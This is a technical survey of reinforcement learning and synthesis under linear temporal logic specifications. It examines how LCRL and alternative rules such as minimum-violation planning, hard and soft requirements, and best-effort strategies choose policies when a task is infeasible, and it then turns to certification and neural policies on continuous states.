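The learner takes the sure reward at η = 0.5 and the gamble at η = 0.9, switching at about η = 0.82. The definition of closeness does not include η, so it cannot rank the sure reward higher at one value and the gamble higher at the other.

The corollary fails even if the definition is read as an average and η is kept close to 1. Suppose a task has only the sets A and B. With probability 0.3, one policy visits each set ten times before falling into C, and otherwise it falls in at once. A second policy always visits A once. The first policy crosses fewer distinct sets on average (0.6 against 1), but the learner chooses it because its expected number of rewards is higher (6 against 1).

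The corollary can fail without any randomness. A step that visits several due sets at once removes them all from the list but earns only one reward. In the task with four regions, one room might have the labels A, B and D together, while another route leads through A and then B in separate cells. The robot can take only one. It visits three distinct sets for one reward in the room, or two sets for two rewards along the route. Since 1 − η² is greater than 1 − η for every η between 0 and 1, the learner takes the route, although the room is closer by the definition.

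The corollary does hold in a deterministic model in which no step visits two sets at once. In such a model, the number of rewards equals the number of distinct sets the robot has visited, until it has visited them all. After that, the number of distinct sets visited cannot increase, and further rewards only break ties.

### Four cases

**B is unreachable.** Suppose a wall cuts off B in the running example, the automaton has separate accepting sets for A and B, and the state records the list of sets still to be visited. The robot earns one reward for its first visit to A. After that, B stays on the list forever, so every action has value 0 and the learner has no preference between staying safe and entering C.

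This indifference matters because the policies in the 2023 article choose uniformly at random among actions with the same optimal return. If the robot can reach C from every cell, wandering at random will eventually take it there with probability 1. By the definition of closeness, the wandering policy is no worse than the safe one, since both cross the accepting set for A. Giving □¬C its own accepting set would not help, because the robot would earn the reward for that set at its first safe step and gain nothing more by staying safe.

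With the three-state automaton, the robot earns no reward, even for its first visit to A. The automaton's only accepting state, "both seen", requires a visit to B, so the robot wanders from the start. The two automata accept the same runs but lead the learner to prefer different behavior.

Only the completed task earns a reward. In the 2023 article, the automaton for Pacman reaches its single accepting state after Pacman has eaten both pieces of food. If the second piece is unreachable, eating the first earns nothing, so a Pacman that eats the first piece and evades the ghosts has the same return as one that runs straight into a ghost. Both cross zero accepting sets. The same problem affects tasks with a fixed order. One of the article's Minecraft tasks is to collect wood, grass and iron and then go to a craft table. Without the table, an agent that collects all three items earns the same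 return as one that stands still.

*Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) criticizes an earlier method that tries to cross as many accepting sets as possible. In the paper's example, a vehicle must visit three goals in order and avoid obstacles. The automaton has only one accepting set, so if the vehicle cannot reach it, the earlier method returns no solution. LCRL would still return a policy, but an arbitrary one, which is arguably worse because the operator gets no warning.

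A different automaton for the same formula can remove the problem. Pacman's goal amounts to eating both pieces in either order, so the engineer can keep the same automaton states and define two accepting sets. Each piece has its own set, which contains the states in which Pacman has eaten that piece. A run must still visit both sets infinitely often, which requires eating both pieces, but eating just one now earns a reward and crosses one set. This change affects the definition of closeness as well as the return.

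Another remedy is to change the reward. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also rewards progress through automaton states that are not accepting. It keeps a second list, which holds the intermediate states not yet visited in the current round, so that the agent cannot collect rewards by moving back and forth between two of them. The agent would then earn a reward for eating the first piece of food. The number of rewards for partial progress would still depend on how many intermediate states the translation happened to create.

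**C is unavoidable.** For □¬C alone, the automaton has one accepting state, and it stays there as long as the robot stays out of C. Under the 2023 rule, every safe step earns a reward, so J is the number of steps that the robot survives. If the robot enters C with probability h at each step, the scaled return is

(1 − η)(1 − h) / (1 − η(1 − h)).

At η = 0.99, this is 0.91 for a careful policy with h = 0.001 and 0.50 for a careless one with h = 0.01. The learner chooses the careful policy, as most operators would want. The two policies are equal by the definition of closeness, because there is only one accepting set and both can cross it, so the reward gives a better ranking than the definition it is supposed to implement. But under the 2019 rule, a lone accepting set earns only one reward per run, so the preference for long survival disappears.

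Even under the 2023 rule, η affects how much risk the learner takes. Suppose one policy survives exactly ten steps, while another has a 0.2 chance of surviving 100 steps and otherwise enters C immediately. At η = 0.9, their scaled returns are 0.65 and 0.20, so the learner chooses the first policy. At η = 0.99, they are 0.096 and 0.127, so it chooses the second. An engineer who raised η to get a more accurate probability estimate would therefore also change how much risk the robot takes.

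**The formula is contradictory.** If the translation tool removes every part of the automaton that cannot lead to acceptance, only a violation sink remains. The training loop then ends each episode before the first move, so the learner never receives a reward and the program returns whatever policy its starting values imply. A less thorough tool may leave some accepting states in place. For □◇A ∧ ◇□¬A, the learner might then earn one reward for the jump by which the automaton guesses that A will never occur again, but that reward does not indicate where the robot should go. The emptiness check would have revealed the error before training, and the engineer should correct the formula.

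LCRL's own probability estimates cannot replace the checks. In every row of the following table, the true maximum probability of satisfying the specification is 0. The table assumes perfect learning, a Q-table that starts at zero and η = 0.99. For the case where only B is unreachable, it also assumes that the robot can reach A with certainty and avoid C forever.

| Case | Value estimate | Counting estimate |
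|---|---|---|
| B unreachable, two accepting sets | 0.01 | 1 |
| B unreachable, three-state automaton | 0 | 1 |
| Second piece of food unreachable | 0 | greatest chance of evading the ghosts forever |
| C unavoidable, h = 0.001 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Contradictory formula, only a sink left | 0 | 0 |

The two estimates go wrong for different reasons, so comparing them helps detect errors. A large disagreement means at least one is wrong. Raising η also exposes the error in the fourth row, where the value estimate falls to 0.50 at η = 0.999 and to 0.09 at η = 0.9999.

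### What the visited sets reveal

Two engineers can thus write the same requirement and get different best-available policies if they use different translation tools or different values of η. An operator therefore cannot predict from the formula alone what the robot will do when the task is impossible.

In the 2023 article, Hasanbeig and colleagues add a defence of counting accepting sets that is absent from the preprint and the thesis. They argue that the sets visited in the states where the robot finally circulates show which part of the formula the policy can satisfy. Their translation partly supports this, because each subformula that begins with "always" has its own accepting set. If the robot keeps crossing the set that belongs to □◇A, then □◇A is true of that run. An engineer who sees that the set for A recurs and the set for B does not has a clue about where to look for the fault.

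The inference works in only one direction, because a set that does not recur may belong to a requirement the robot could have met. After the first visit to A, LCRL gives the robot no reason to go back, so the learned policy may never return to A even though □◇A is feasible. The method also needs a formula with several "always" parts and a translation that keeps their accepting sets separate. It therefore gives no information about partial progress in the Minecraft task, whose formula has no "always" part, or in the running example with the three-state automaton.

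If the engineer knows which transitions are possible, repeating the graph analysis with some requirements left out is more reliable. For example, the engineer can test □◇A ∧ □¬C and □◇B ∧ □¬C separately. Suppose A and B are in rooms behind separate one-way doors. Both shorter formulas are feasible, but the full specification is not, because the robot cannot leave the room it enters. LCRL gives the same single reward for either room, so its choice between them is arbitrary. If A is a charging point and B is a patient who needs medicine, the operator will have a strong preference, but the formula does not rank the two visits.

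## Choosing a different rule for the best-available policy

The preference that the formula lacks has to come from a person, and researchers have proposed several ways to state it. A small delivery task shows how they differ. A robot must take one parcel to A and another to B, and it must never enter C:

◇A ∧ ◇B ∧ □¬C

Every route to B leads through C, so no policy can satisfy the formula. Two policies are worth considering: the A-only policy, which delivers to A and stays out of C, and the crossing policy, which drives through C once and delivers both parcels.

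### A price for each requirement

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) writes each requirement as a separate formula with its own reward and searches for the run whose satisfied formulas have the largest total reward. Suppose each delivery is worth 5 and staying out of C is worth 20. The A-only policy then earns 25 and the crossing policy earns 10. If staying out of C is worth only 2, the totals are 7 and 10, so the robot crosses. The choice depends only on the rewards that each policy forgoes, which are 5 for the missed delivery and either 20 or 2 for entering C.

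Testing every subset of n formulas can take 2^n runs of a model checker. Tůmová and colleagues need only one search. They give each formula its own automaton, with a violation sink so that violating one formula does not block the others. A combined automaton then works in rounds. It may skip any formula in a round, but to collect a formula's reward it must pass through all of that formula's accepting sets. A run that violates a formula can collect that formula's reward only finitely many times, so the algorithm looks for a loop with the most valuable round and a path that leads to it. For a product automaton of size P, the search takes time of order P log P, but P can grow exponentially with the total length of the formulas.

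An implementer should change the line of the pseudocode that stops the search once the best total equals the number of formulas, because that test is correct only if every reward is 1. With rewards of 5, 5 and 3, a robot that stands outside C earns 3, which equals the number of formulas, so the search could stop there.

The paper's example is a rescue mission with three vehicles, three captured units and seven enemy targets. Rescuing a unit is worth 10 and saving a vehicle is worth 1. Two rules about the order of the pickups are each listed at 10. At least one vehicle must be lost, and two of the units cannot both be rescued. The program found a plan that rescues two units and loses one vehicle, with a reported total of 32. If the plan follows both ordering rules, the listed values add up to 42, so the reported total is correct only if the two rules count as a single rule worth 10. The example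 shows that the method runs, but the paper gives no timings to show how well it scales.

The choice of policy depends on how the person divides the task. Suppose staying out of C is worth 8. If the two deliveries are separate formulas worth 5 each, the robot loses only 5 by missing B, so it stays out of C. If "deliver to A and B" is one formula worth 10, the robot loses all 10 by missing B, so it crosses C. The wording within each formula doesn't matter, because the reward depends only on whether the run satisfies the formula. In LCRL, wording can affect the count of accepting sets.

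A single reward for □¬C is also all or nothing. Once the robot has entered C, entering it again doesn't lower the reward any further.

Tůmová and colleagues assume that the robot's moves always work as intended. In an MDP, the natural counterpart of their objective is to maximise the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the probability of satisfying its formula. They credit Courcoubetis and Yannakakis with solving this problem in 1998 using linear programming, in time exponential in the size of the automata.

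For finite tasks such as these deliveries, a learner does not need a model. The state records which parcels have arrived and whether the robot has entered C. The program gives a reward of 5 the first time each parcel is delivered and subtracts a penalty the first time the robot enters C. Ordinary Q-learning then applies, but its discount can reverse the operator's ranking of policies. Suppose the penalty for C is 2, and the crossing policy enters C at step 30 and reaches B at step 60. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the reward for crossing is worth 2.74 and the penalty 1.48. With a discount of 0.95, the reward is worth 0.23 and the penalty 0.43, so the learner stays out of C although crossing is better under the operator's undiscounted values.

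Cai and colleagues have worked since 2020 on relaxed product models, which penalize violations step by step. In a relaxed product, the agent may also choose an automaton transition that the true label does not permit, with a penalty that grows with the difference between the true label and a permitted one. The model can thus count the robot as having visited B when it has not, or as being outside C when it is inside. This makes acceptance reachable, and a learner can balance the penalty against the reward for visiting accepting sets without knowing the transition probabilities.

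Penalising each step in C gives the robot a reason to leave quickly. It also makes the decision to enter C depend on the length of the passage. If pretending to deliver carries a penalty of 5 and each step in C a penalty of 2, crossing three C cells adds up to 6, so the robot stays out and pretends to deliver. For a recurring task such as □◇B, the robot would have to pretend again in every round, making the total penalty infinite. The engineer then has to compare discounted penalties or penalties per step, and these two measures can favour different policies.

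### Hard and soft requirements

A person who cannot name prices may still know which requirements are essential. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018), in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, take one hard formula that the controller must satisfy and several soft ones of the form □φ. The inner formula φ must not contain "until" or "eventually" once every negation stands directly in front of a basic fact. A soft requirement can hold to four degrees:

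- φ is always true (□φ).
- φ is true from some point on (◇□φ).
- φ is true again and again (□◇φ).
- None of these holds.

The environment here is adversarial rather than random, so a controller reaches a degree only if it does so against every possible behaviour of the environment. To compare two controllers, the program first counts the soft requirements that are true infinitely often. It breaks ties by counting those that are true at least from some point on, and then those that are always true.

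The search fixes a maximum number of controller states and translates the problem into MaxSAT. A MaxSAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy all the hard clauses and maximize the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses. For n soft requirements, weights of n², n and 1 for the three degrees reproduce the ranking exactly. If the result is not good enough, the program allows more states. The number of states needed has a theoretical upper limit, but Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2019) call it impractically large in *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* and also stop the search at a chosen size, running time or score.

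In an example from Dimitrova and colleagues, a museum robot must keep leading visitors through two exhibitions, and the key to one of them is in the staff office. The soft requirements are to stay out of the office and the library, and to avoid a narrow passage when it is occupied. No controller with six or fewer states satisfied the hard formula. With eight states, the solver took about 48 minutes and found a controller that scored 25 out of 39. With ten, it found one that scored 30 but hit the two-hour limit before finishing. Dimitrova and colleagues nevertheless state that this controller is optimal.

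The weights for the three soft requirements are 9, 3 and 1, so the scores can be decoded. The eight-state robot enters the office once, never enters the library and always uses the passage, even when it is occupied. The ten-state robot also enters the office once but alternates between the library and the passage, so it breaks the rules against entering the library and using an occupied passage on only some tours. Its score is higher because the program counts partial compliance first. If the program first counted the requirements that always hold, the eight-state robot would score higher because it never enters the library. Dimitrova and colleagues describe both orders and say that the better one depends on the application.

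In the delivery task, the engineer could make both deliveries hard requirements and □¬C a soft one. The crossing policy is then the best available, because it stays out of C from some point on. The 2018 method only allows soft requirements of the form □φ, so the engineer cannot use it to make the delivery to B, ◇B, soft. The 2019 version allows any LTL formula as a soft requirement and adds priorities. If □¬C and the delivery to A are hard and the delivery to B is soft, the A-only policy is the best available.

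The degrees still do not count violations, so a robot that enters C a thousand times and then stops gets the same degree as one that enters it once. Equivalent formulas can also get different scores. □φ and □□φ mean the same, but relaxing □φ to "again and again" gives □◇φ, which requires φ to be true infinitely often, while relaxing □□φ in the same way gives □◇□φ, which requires φ to be true from some point on. A robot that enters the library on every other tour therefore gets partial credit for □¬library and none for □□¬library.

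The method needs a complete description of what the environment can do, and it scales poorly to large sets of soft requirements. For a power network with four supplies, eight loads and 23 soft requirements, translation took 27 seconds. The search for a four-state controller then took about 5 seconds, but a search for a six-state controller produced no result in two hours.

### Ranking the requirements

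Ranking the formulas strictly avoids having to choose a weight for each one. Tůmová and colleagues note that their method produces such a ranking if the reward for each formula is twice the reward for the next. For □¬C, ◇A and ◇B, ranked in that order, the rewards are 4, 2 and 1. The A-only policy earns 4 + 2 = 6, and the crossing policy earns 2 + 1 = 3. No number of deliveries can make up for entering C, because each reward is greater than the sum of all the lower ones.

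This device fails once chance is involved. Suppose a robot can stand still, which is safe and earns a reward of 4, or follow a policy that always delivers both parcels but enters C in half of its runs. The risky policy has an expected reward of 0.5 × 4 + 2 + 1 = 5, so the robot chooses it over standing still. Raising the reward for safety to 400 reduces the risk the robot will accept but doesn't eliminate it. The robot would still accept up to 0.0075 extra probability of entering C in return for both deliveries.

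In an MDP, the program has to maximise the probabilities one after another. For each state, it computes the greatest probability of never entering C and deletes every action that lowers it. Among the policies that remain, it maximises the probability of meeting the next requirement, and so on. Deleting actions is enough when the first requirement is safety. If the first requirement is a delivery, the robot could still choose "wait" forever, so the program must also ensure that the robot eventually sets off.

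With safety ranked first, the A-only policy beats the crossing policy whatever the deliveries are worth. However, any difference in safety, however small, also outweighs everything ranked below it. Suppose the way to A passes beside C, with a one-in-a-million risk of sliding in, and the robot can stand still without risk. If safety is ranked first, the robot will never leave its base. With penalties of 5 for each missed delivery and 20 for entering C, the trip to A has an expected penalty of about 5.00002, against 10 for standing still, so the robot goes. An operator who finds both rules too extreme can require a minimum probability of staying out of C, for example 0.9999, and maximise deliveries subject to it.

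Damm and Finkbeiner use a different rule for ranked lists. According to Tůmová and colleagues, it satisfies the longest possible initial part of the list. In the order C, B, A, that part contains only C, so the robot has no reason to visit A. The one-after-another method leaves out B but still delivers to A.

Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015) apply a ranking within a single finite task. Their policy maximises the probability of completing the task, then the expected progress towards it, and finally keeps the expected cost low. The task must be co-safe. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) defines this to mean that every run that satisfies the formula does so after finitely many steps, whatever follows. □¬C is not co-safe, but the engineer can require the robot to avoid C until each delivery:

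(¬C U A) ∧ (¬C U B)

*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) explains that the probability of completing such a task is the probability of reaching an accepting state of the product, which value iteration can compute. In the delivery task this probability is 0 for every policy, so the rule compares policies by progress, which measures how much closer each automaton transition brings the run to acceptance. Delivering to A counts as progress, but driving on to B through C adds none, because entering C before reaching B makes acceptance impossible. The rule therefore chooses the policy that delivers only to A. After that delivery, only the cost criterion discourages the robot from entering C.

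When progress is scored by automaton states, different translations of the same specification may lead to different policies. For co-safe formulas, the program can prevent this by always reducing the automaton to its smallest form. This form is unique for a deterministic automaton on finite sequences, so equivalent formulas get the same scores.

### Best-effort strategies

Best-effort synthesis adds nothing to the formula and requires only that the robot not pass up a chance of success for no reason. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) uses a definition that Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin developed for LTL and for LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs. One strategy dominates another if it completes the task against every environment behaviour that the other succeeds against, and strictly dominates it if it also succeeds against at least one more. A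 strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

A best-effort strategy always exists. If some strategy can guarantee success, the best-effort strategies are exactly those that do. The algorithm translates the task and the assumptions about the environment into automata and solves two main games on their product. Solving the adversarial game gives the states from which the robot can guarantee success, and solving the cooperative game gives those from which it can succeed if the environment helps. An auxiliary game rules out environment moves that would violate the assumptions. The robot follows the adversarial game's winning strategy wherever there is one and the cooperative game's strategy elsewhere. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formulas, as it is for ordinary synthesis.

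De Giacomo and colleagues tested three implementations on a game in which the environment sends requests to increment a binary counter, and the agent must get every bit to 1. The environment guarantees between one and ten requests in a row, depending on the case. With eight bits, a counter that starts at zero needs 255 increments, so the agent depends on the environment's help in all ten cases. The fastest implementation solved them all, while the other two ran out of time at eight or more guaranteed requests. None of them solved a nine-bit game within the 1,000-second limit. Solving the cooperative game took less than 10% of the total time, because translating the formulas took most of it. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) likewise concludes that returning a best-effort strategy instead of giving up is feasible in practice.

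For the delivery task, however, the rule does not distinguish between the two policies. Neither satisfies the full formula against any behaviour of the environment, so neither dominates the other. A robot that drives in circles or parks in C is also best-effort.

The rule becomes useful when success is possible but not assured. Suppose B has a side door that a caretaker may or may not open. The policy of delivering to A, waiting at the side door and going in if it opens satisfies the formula against some behaviours of the caretaker, so it strictly dominates both the A-only policy and the crossing policy. But the rule does not account for how likely each behaviour is. If there are two side doors and the robot can try only one, both choices are best-effort, even if one door is open on 99 days out of 100 and the other on only one.

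*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) combines best effort with a preference order. The person lists increasingly demanding goals, each of which implies the one before. At every moment, the robot guarantees the most demanding goal it can and keeps open the most demanding further goal it could still reach with the environment's help. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot must clean an office and should preferably also clean a laboratory behind gates that the building manager may close. Going to the laboratory first could trap the robot before it reaches the office, so it takes the ungated route to the office, cleans it, and then cleans the laboratory if the gates are still open. The running time grows only quadratically with the number of goals.

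For the deliveries, the person chooses between the two policies by how they order the list of goals. If they list "A without C" and then "A and B without C", the robot will deliver to A and use the side door if it opens. If they instead list "A", "A and B" and then "A and B without C", both deliveries are the highest goal that the robot can force, so it will cross C if the side door does not help.

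### Best effort with uncertain probabilities

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to MDPs whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in certain sets, such as the confidence intervals of a finite-sample method. A common approach is to maximise the expected return under the least favourable probabilities, but this often leaves many policies tied. The paper's method selects a tied policy that is not dominated, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under all permitted probabilities and better under some.

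In their two-state example, the robot earns rewards only in the second state. One action leads there with an unknown probability ξ between 0 and 0.5, and the other with probability 2ξ. If ξ is 0, both are worth nothing, so every policy has the same worst case. At ξ = 0.5 and a discount of 0.9, always choosing the likelier action is worth about 6.2, and always choosing the other is worth 4.5. Only the policy that always takes the likelier action is best-effort. (A caption in the paper names the other action by mistake.)

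The algorithm first finds all policies whose worst case is best. If there are several, it keeps those with the best outcome under the most favourable probabilities. If there is still a tie, it compares how quickly each policy's value changes as the probabilities move from the worst case towards the best, and then from the best towards the worst.

Abate and colleagues tested it on slippery grids where each move comes in two versions, one with a fixed risk of slipping and one whose risk is the same or lower. PRISM treats the two as tied. On a grid of 10,000 states, PRISM chose the better version in 21%, 39% or 85% of the states, depending largely on how often the model file listed that version first. Adding a second pass for the most favourable probabilities raised this to 100% in every case and increased the running time from about 50 to about 57 seconds.

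LCRL has this kind of arbitrary tie-breaking problem on infeasible tasks, and the remedy takes little computation. However, the remedy applies to discounted return, not directly to satisfaction probability. It also assumes that the uncertainty in one state is independent of that in the others, which is false if the same wet floor makes a whole corridor slippery. If the task has probability 0 under all permitted probabilities, a return that rewards only completion is the same for every policy, so the rule can't choose between them.

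### What a person has to supply

The rules differ most in the information they need. The table lists their choices in the original task, without side doors.

| Rule | Choice | Added by a person | Learning without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: 5 per delivery, 20 for C | A-only | a price for each requirement | yes, for finite tasks |
| Prices: 5 per delivery, 2 for C | crossing | a price for each requirement | yes, for finite tasks |
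| Relaxed product: 5 per delivery, 2 per step in C, three steps | A-only | a price for each kind of violation | yes |
| Deliveries hard, C soft | crossing | a division into hard and soft | no |
| Safety ranked first | A-only | an order | only approximately |
| Best effort for the whole formula | none | nothing | no |

A learner can only approximate a strict ranking because it has to recognise ties. Two actions with estimated safety 0.9998 and 0.9999 may be equally safe, in which case the robot should choose the one that leads to more deliveries. If the difference is real, it should choose the safer action regardless of deliveries. Sampling cannot prove that two probabilities are equal, so the engineer has to choose a tolerance, within which the robot still trades safety for deliveries. Best-effort synthesis needs no probabilities, but it requires knowing every move the environment could make.

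Penalties and rankings also need to be set by someone with the authority to do so. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks, which suggest a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle and prohibit crossing a double white line. A car that meets a badly parked vehicle on a narrow road may have to break one of these rules to get past. An engineer who sets a penalty of 5 for breaking one rule and 20 for breaking the other is making a decision that arguably belongs to the road authority, and the numbers may be in a configuration file that nobody there will ever read. A ranking or a list of hard requirements is at least easier for an outsider to check.

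### Refusing, stopping and asking

Ordinary synthesis reports failure when it finds no satisfactory controller, and there is a good case for keeping that behaviour. An infeasible specification often means somebody made a mistake, such as putting a wrong label on the map or writing an "always" that should have had a deadline. A robot that switches to the A-only policy without reporting the failure hides the mistake, and the patient at B gets no medicine. Whoever set the violation penalties may also not have anticipated this conflict. If the task can wait, refusing does little harm and brings the problem to a person's attention.

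Refusal works only before the robot sets off. A car in traffic or a drone in the air has to do something, and stopping may be dangerous. The engineer therefore needs a safe-stop policy with its own specification, for example to reach a parking place without entering C and stay there. The engineer also needs the probability that this policy satisfies its specification from every state in which the robot might have to abandon its task, including states reached after a violation.

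Another option is to return a revised specification for approval. Dimitrova and colleagues describe work by Kim and colleagues, who look for the lowest-penalty revision of an inconsistent specification after the user has assigned a penalty to each basic fact. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska studied revision for probabilistic systems. Such a method still needs penalties, but a person sees the proposed formula before the robot acts on it.

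When the list of requirements is short, the program can show the operator the options instead of using costs. The delivery task has three requirements and so eight subsets. The largest feasible ones are {A, not C} and {A, B}, since {B, not C} is impossible, and an operator can choose between these two quickly. Ten requirements have 1,024 subsets, which the program would have to prune before showing the operator the result.

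### Certifying the weaker requirement

The original formula has satisfaction probability 0 whichever rule selects the policy, so a certificate has to state the weaker requirement and the probability of satisfying it. For the A-only policy, it might state that ◇A ∧ □¬C holds with probability at least 0.97, given a list of possible transitions and bounds on their probabilities. For the crossing policy, it would cover ◇A ∧ ◇B and should also state that the robot will enter C, because a reader who sees only the two deliveries could assume that the safety requirement still applies.

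The operator also needs the result of the infeasibility check as evidence that the specification had to be weakened. Training data alone cannot replace this result, since there may be a side door that the robot has never found open.

The weaker requirement is easier to state under some rules than under others. Dimitrova and colleagues prove that each score in their method corresponds to an LTL formula, in which every soft requirement appears in its original form, in a relaxed form or not at all. For the ten-state museum robot, the formula requires the robot to stay out of the office from some point on and to comply with the rules on the library and the passage again and again. The engineer can certify this formula like any other.

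A weighted total does not show which requirements the robot meets or how often. With rewards of 5, 5 and 2, an expected total of 7 could mean that the robot always delivers to A and never enters C, or that it delivers both parcels through C in 70% of runs and in the rest enters C and delivers nothing. Separate probabilities for each requirement are better but still incomplete. If the robot delivers to A with probability 0.9 and stays out of C with probability 0.9, the probability that it does both can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, so the certificate should give the joint probability.

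The choice of formula also affects how much testing can establish. Finite runs alone give no useful lower bound on the probability of □¬C, so a certificate for ◇A ∧ □¬C depends on knowledge about the model. The formula ¬C U A forbids C only until the delivery to A. It is co-safe, so a finite run can show that it was met. If the engineer fixes this formula and the policy before testing, and 200 new independent runs all succeed, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives a success probability of at least 0.985 with 95% confidence. The engineer then needs a separate argument that the robot avoids C after the delivery, for instance because it docks at A and switches off its motors.

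## Neural policies on continuous states: what is lost and what testing can recover

A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so no table can hold an entry for every state. Hasanbeig and colleagues extended LCRL to such systems by replacing the Q-table with neural networks. The automaton, the reward and the list of accepting sets carry over, but the proof that training finds the best policy does not. An engineer can recover a bound by reducing the system to a finite model or by testing the trained policy. Both methods usually certify less than the original infinite specification.

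### One network for each automaton state

For continuous states and a finite choice of actions, Hasanbeig and colleagues use neural fitted Q-iteration, which gathers experience before learning from it. As the robot explores, the program records the state, action, next state, reward and automaton state at each step. It restarts the robot after every reward, or after a set number of steps without one. Each automaton state has its own network, trained on the steps taken in that automaton state. As in the table version, the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If a step changes the automaton state, that value comes from the new automaton state's network. Training starts with the accepting states and works backwards, so the value of finishing the task can reach the earliest stage in one sweep.

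The printed loss function is missing a pair of brackets, which gives the value of the next state the wrong sign, so an implementer should take the target from the pseudocode.

Hasanbeig and colleagues also tried a single network with the automaton state as an extra input, and it performed poorly. If the stages of a task are numbered, a network tends to treat stages 5 and 6 as similar, even though the robot may have to drive in opposite directions in them. Separate networks for each stage avoid this, but they share no experience, so what the robot learns about steering in stage 5 doesn't help it in stage 6.

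With continuous actions, finding the best next action would itself be an optimisation problem at every update. The program therefore trains two networks per automaton state. The actor outputs an action, and the critic estimates its Q-value. The critic learns from stored steps, and the program adjusts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Each network also has a slowly changing copy, which supplies the targets. If θ are the network's weights and θ′ the copy's, each update sets

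θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′

with τ below 1. An automaton with 13 states therefore needs 52 networks.

### Where the finite-state argument fails

With continuous states, a satisfying run still earns rewards forever and a failing run only finitely many, so a policy's scaled return is still its satisfaction probability plus partial credit for failing runs. Hasanbeig and colleagues state the optimality theorem in the 2023 article for MDPs with continuous states and actions, but it does not hold in that setting. The theorem needs one discount factor that works for all policies, and with infinitely many policies there may be none.

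Suppose the robot chooses a steering angle x between 0 and 0.4. The run satisfies the specification with probability 0.6 − x², fails after one reward with probability x, and otherwise fails without a reward. The scaled return is

0.6 − x² + (1 − η)x,

which is greatest at x = (1 − η)/2. The best angle is 0, but for every η below 1 a perfect learner steers slightly off it. The loss is small here, 0.0025 at η = 0.9, and it vanishes as η approaches 1. Still, no η below 1 gives the exact maximum, which is what the theorem promises.

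End components are no longer enough either, as Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logics* (2020). Suppose a vehicle keeps circling between A and B and moves a little further from C on each lap, so that its risk of sliding into C on lap n is 1/(n + 1)². It stays safe forever with probability

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2,

but it never reaches a set of states in which success is certain. A calculation that looks for such a set would give this policy a probability of 0.

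The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the program to update every action in every state repeatedly. A robot with real-valued coordinates rarely returns to exactly the same state, so the network has to interpolate between the states in its data. An update for one state also changes the values of others, including values that were already right. This is a serious problem near the edge of a crater, where the true value can drop from almost 1 to 0 within a metre while the network's estimate falls gradually.

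Interpolation can even make the values grow without limit. Take a network with a single weight w that gives one state the value w and the next state the value 2w. The step between them earns no reward, so LCRL doesn't discount it. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update on this step gives

w ← w + 0.1 (2w − w) = 1.1w.

After 50 updates, w is 117 times its starting value, even if no reward follows and both true values are 0. A table would copy the second value into the first entry and then stop changing. Hasanbeig and colleagues use the slowly changing copies because direct updates are prone to diverge, but in this example the copies only slow the growth.

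Even a stable training run may end at a poor policy. Training moves the actor towards actions the critic currently scores higher, so the actor can settle where every small change looks worse, even though a very different action would be better. A network of fixed size may also be unable to represent the best policy. Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote in their 2022 software paper that the guarantees hold "only asymptotically" with function approximators. This is too generous, because unlimited training doesn't remove either obstacle. The 2023 article more accurately describes convergence guarantees for neural methods as "not well developed" and puts the suboptimality of the resulting policies "out of the scope of this work".

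### What the continuous experiments measured

The 2023 article has seven continuous benchmarks. LCRL's estimate of the satisfaction probability is 0.991 ± 0.002 for the first Mars-rover task and 0.992 ± 0.006 for the second. Neither has a reference value, because a model checker can compute the exact probability only after the system is reduced to a finite model. For the three other rover tasks and the cart-pole task, all trained with actor-critic methods, the table gives neither an estimated nor an exact probability. It also gives neither for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the agent learned over 400,000 episodes.

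The narrow range around 0.991 shows that the ten training runs agreed, but they could share an error. One likely source is taking the maximum over actions. If each of the rover's five actions had a true value of 0.9 and an independent estimation error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest of the five estimates would average about 0.96.

Hasanbeig and colleagues list 0.991, the largest Q-value in the starting state, as their estimate of the maximum satisfaction probability, but its scale is also unclear because the table does not state it. The rescaling formula assumes that a satisfying run keeps earning rewards, but here the robot restarts after its first reward. The stored experience then contains no later rewards, and a finished task has a value of about r_p instead of r_p/(1 − η), a tenfold difference at η = 0.9. If 0.991 is in units of r_p, it estimates the chance of earning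 a first reward, which equals the satisfaction probability only if nothing can go wrong afterwards.

The 2020 paper gives more direct evidence because it reports tests of the trained policies. In the cart-pole task, a cart must balance a pole while moving back and forth forever between two regions of a track. In the Melas Chasma task, a simulated rover must visit one group of sites on Mars and then another while avoiding unsafe terrain. In the Victoria crater task, the rover must visit twelve points in order without falling in. The last column gives the result of the same learning method without the automaton.

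| Task | Tests | Success with automaton | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, alternating regions | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Melas Chasma | 18,202 landing positions | 98.8% | 21.4% |
| Victoria crater | 200 | 100% | 0% |

These were strong results for 2020, and they show that the automaton helps a learner through long tasks with rare rewards. Hasanbeig and colleagues also call the alternating task impossible for conventional reinforcement learning, which is doubtful. If the cart's state includes its velocity, as is usual for this benchmark, a policy without memory can keep going in its current direction and turn round at each end, so the 0% result is a failure of training.

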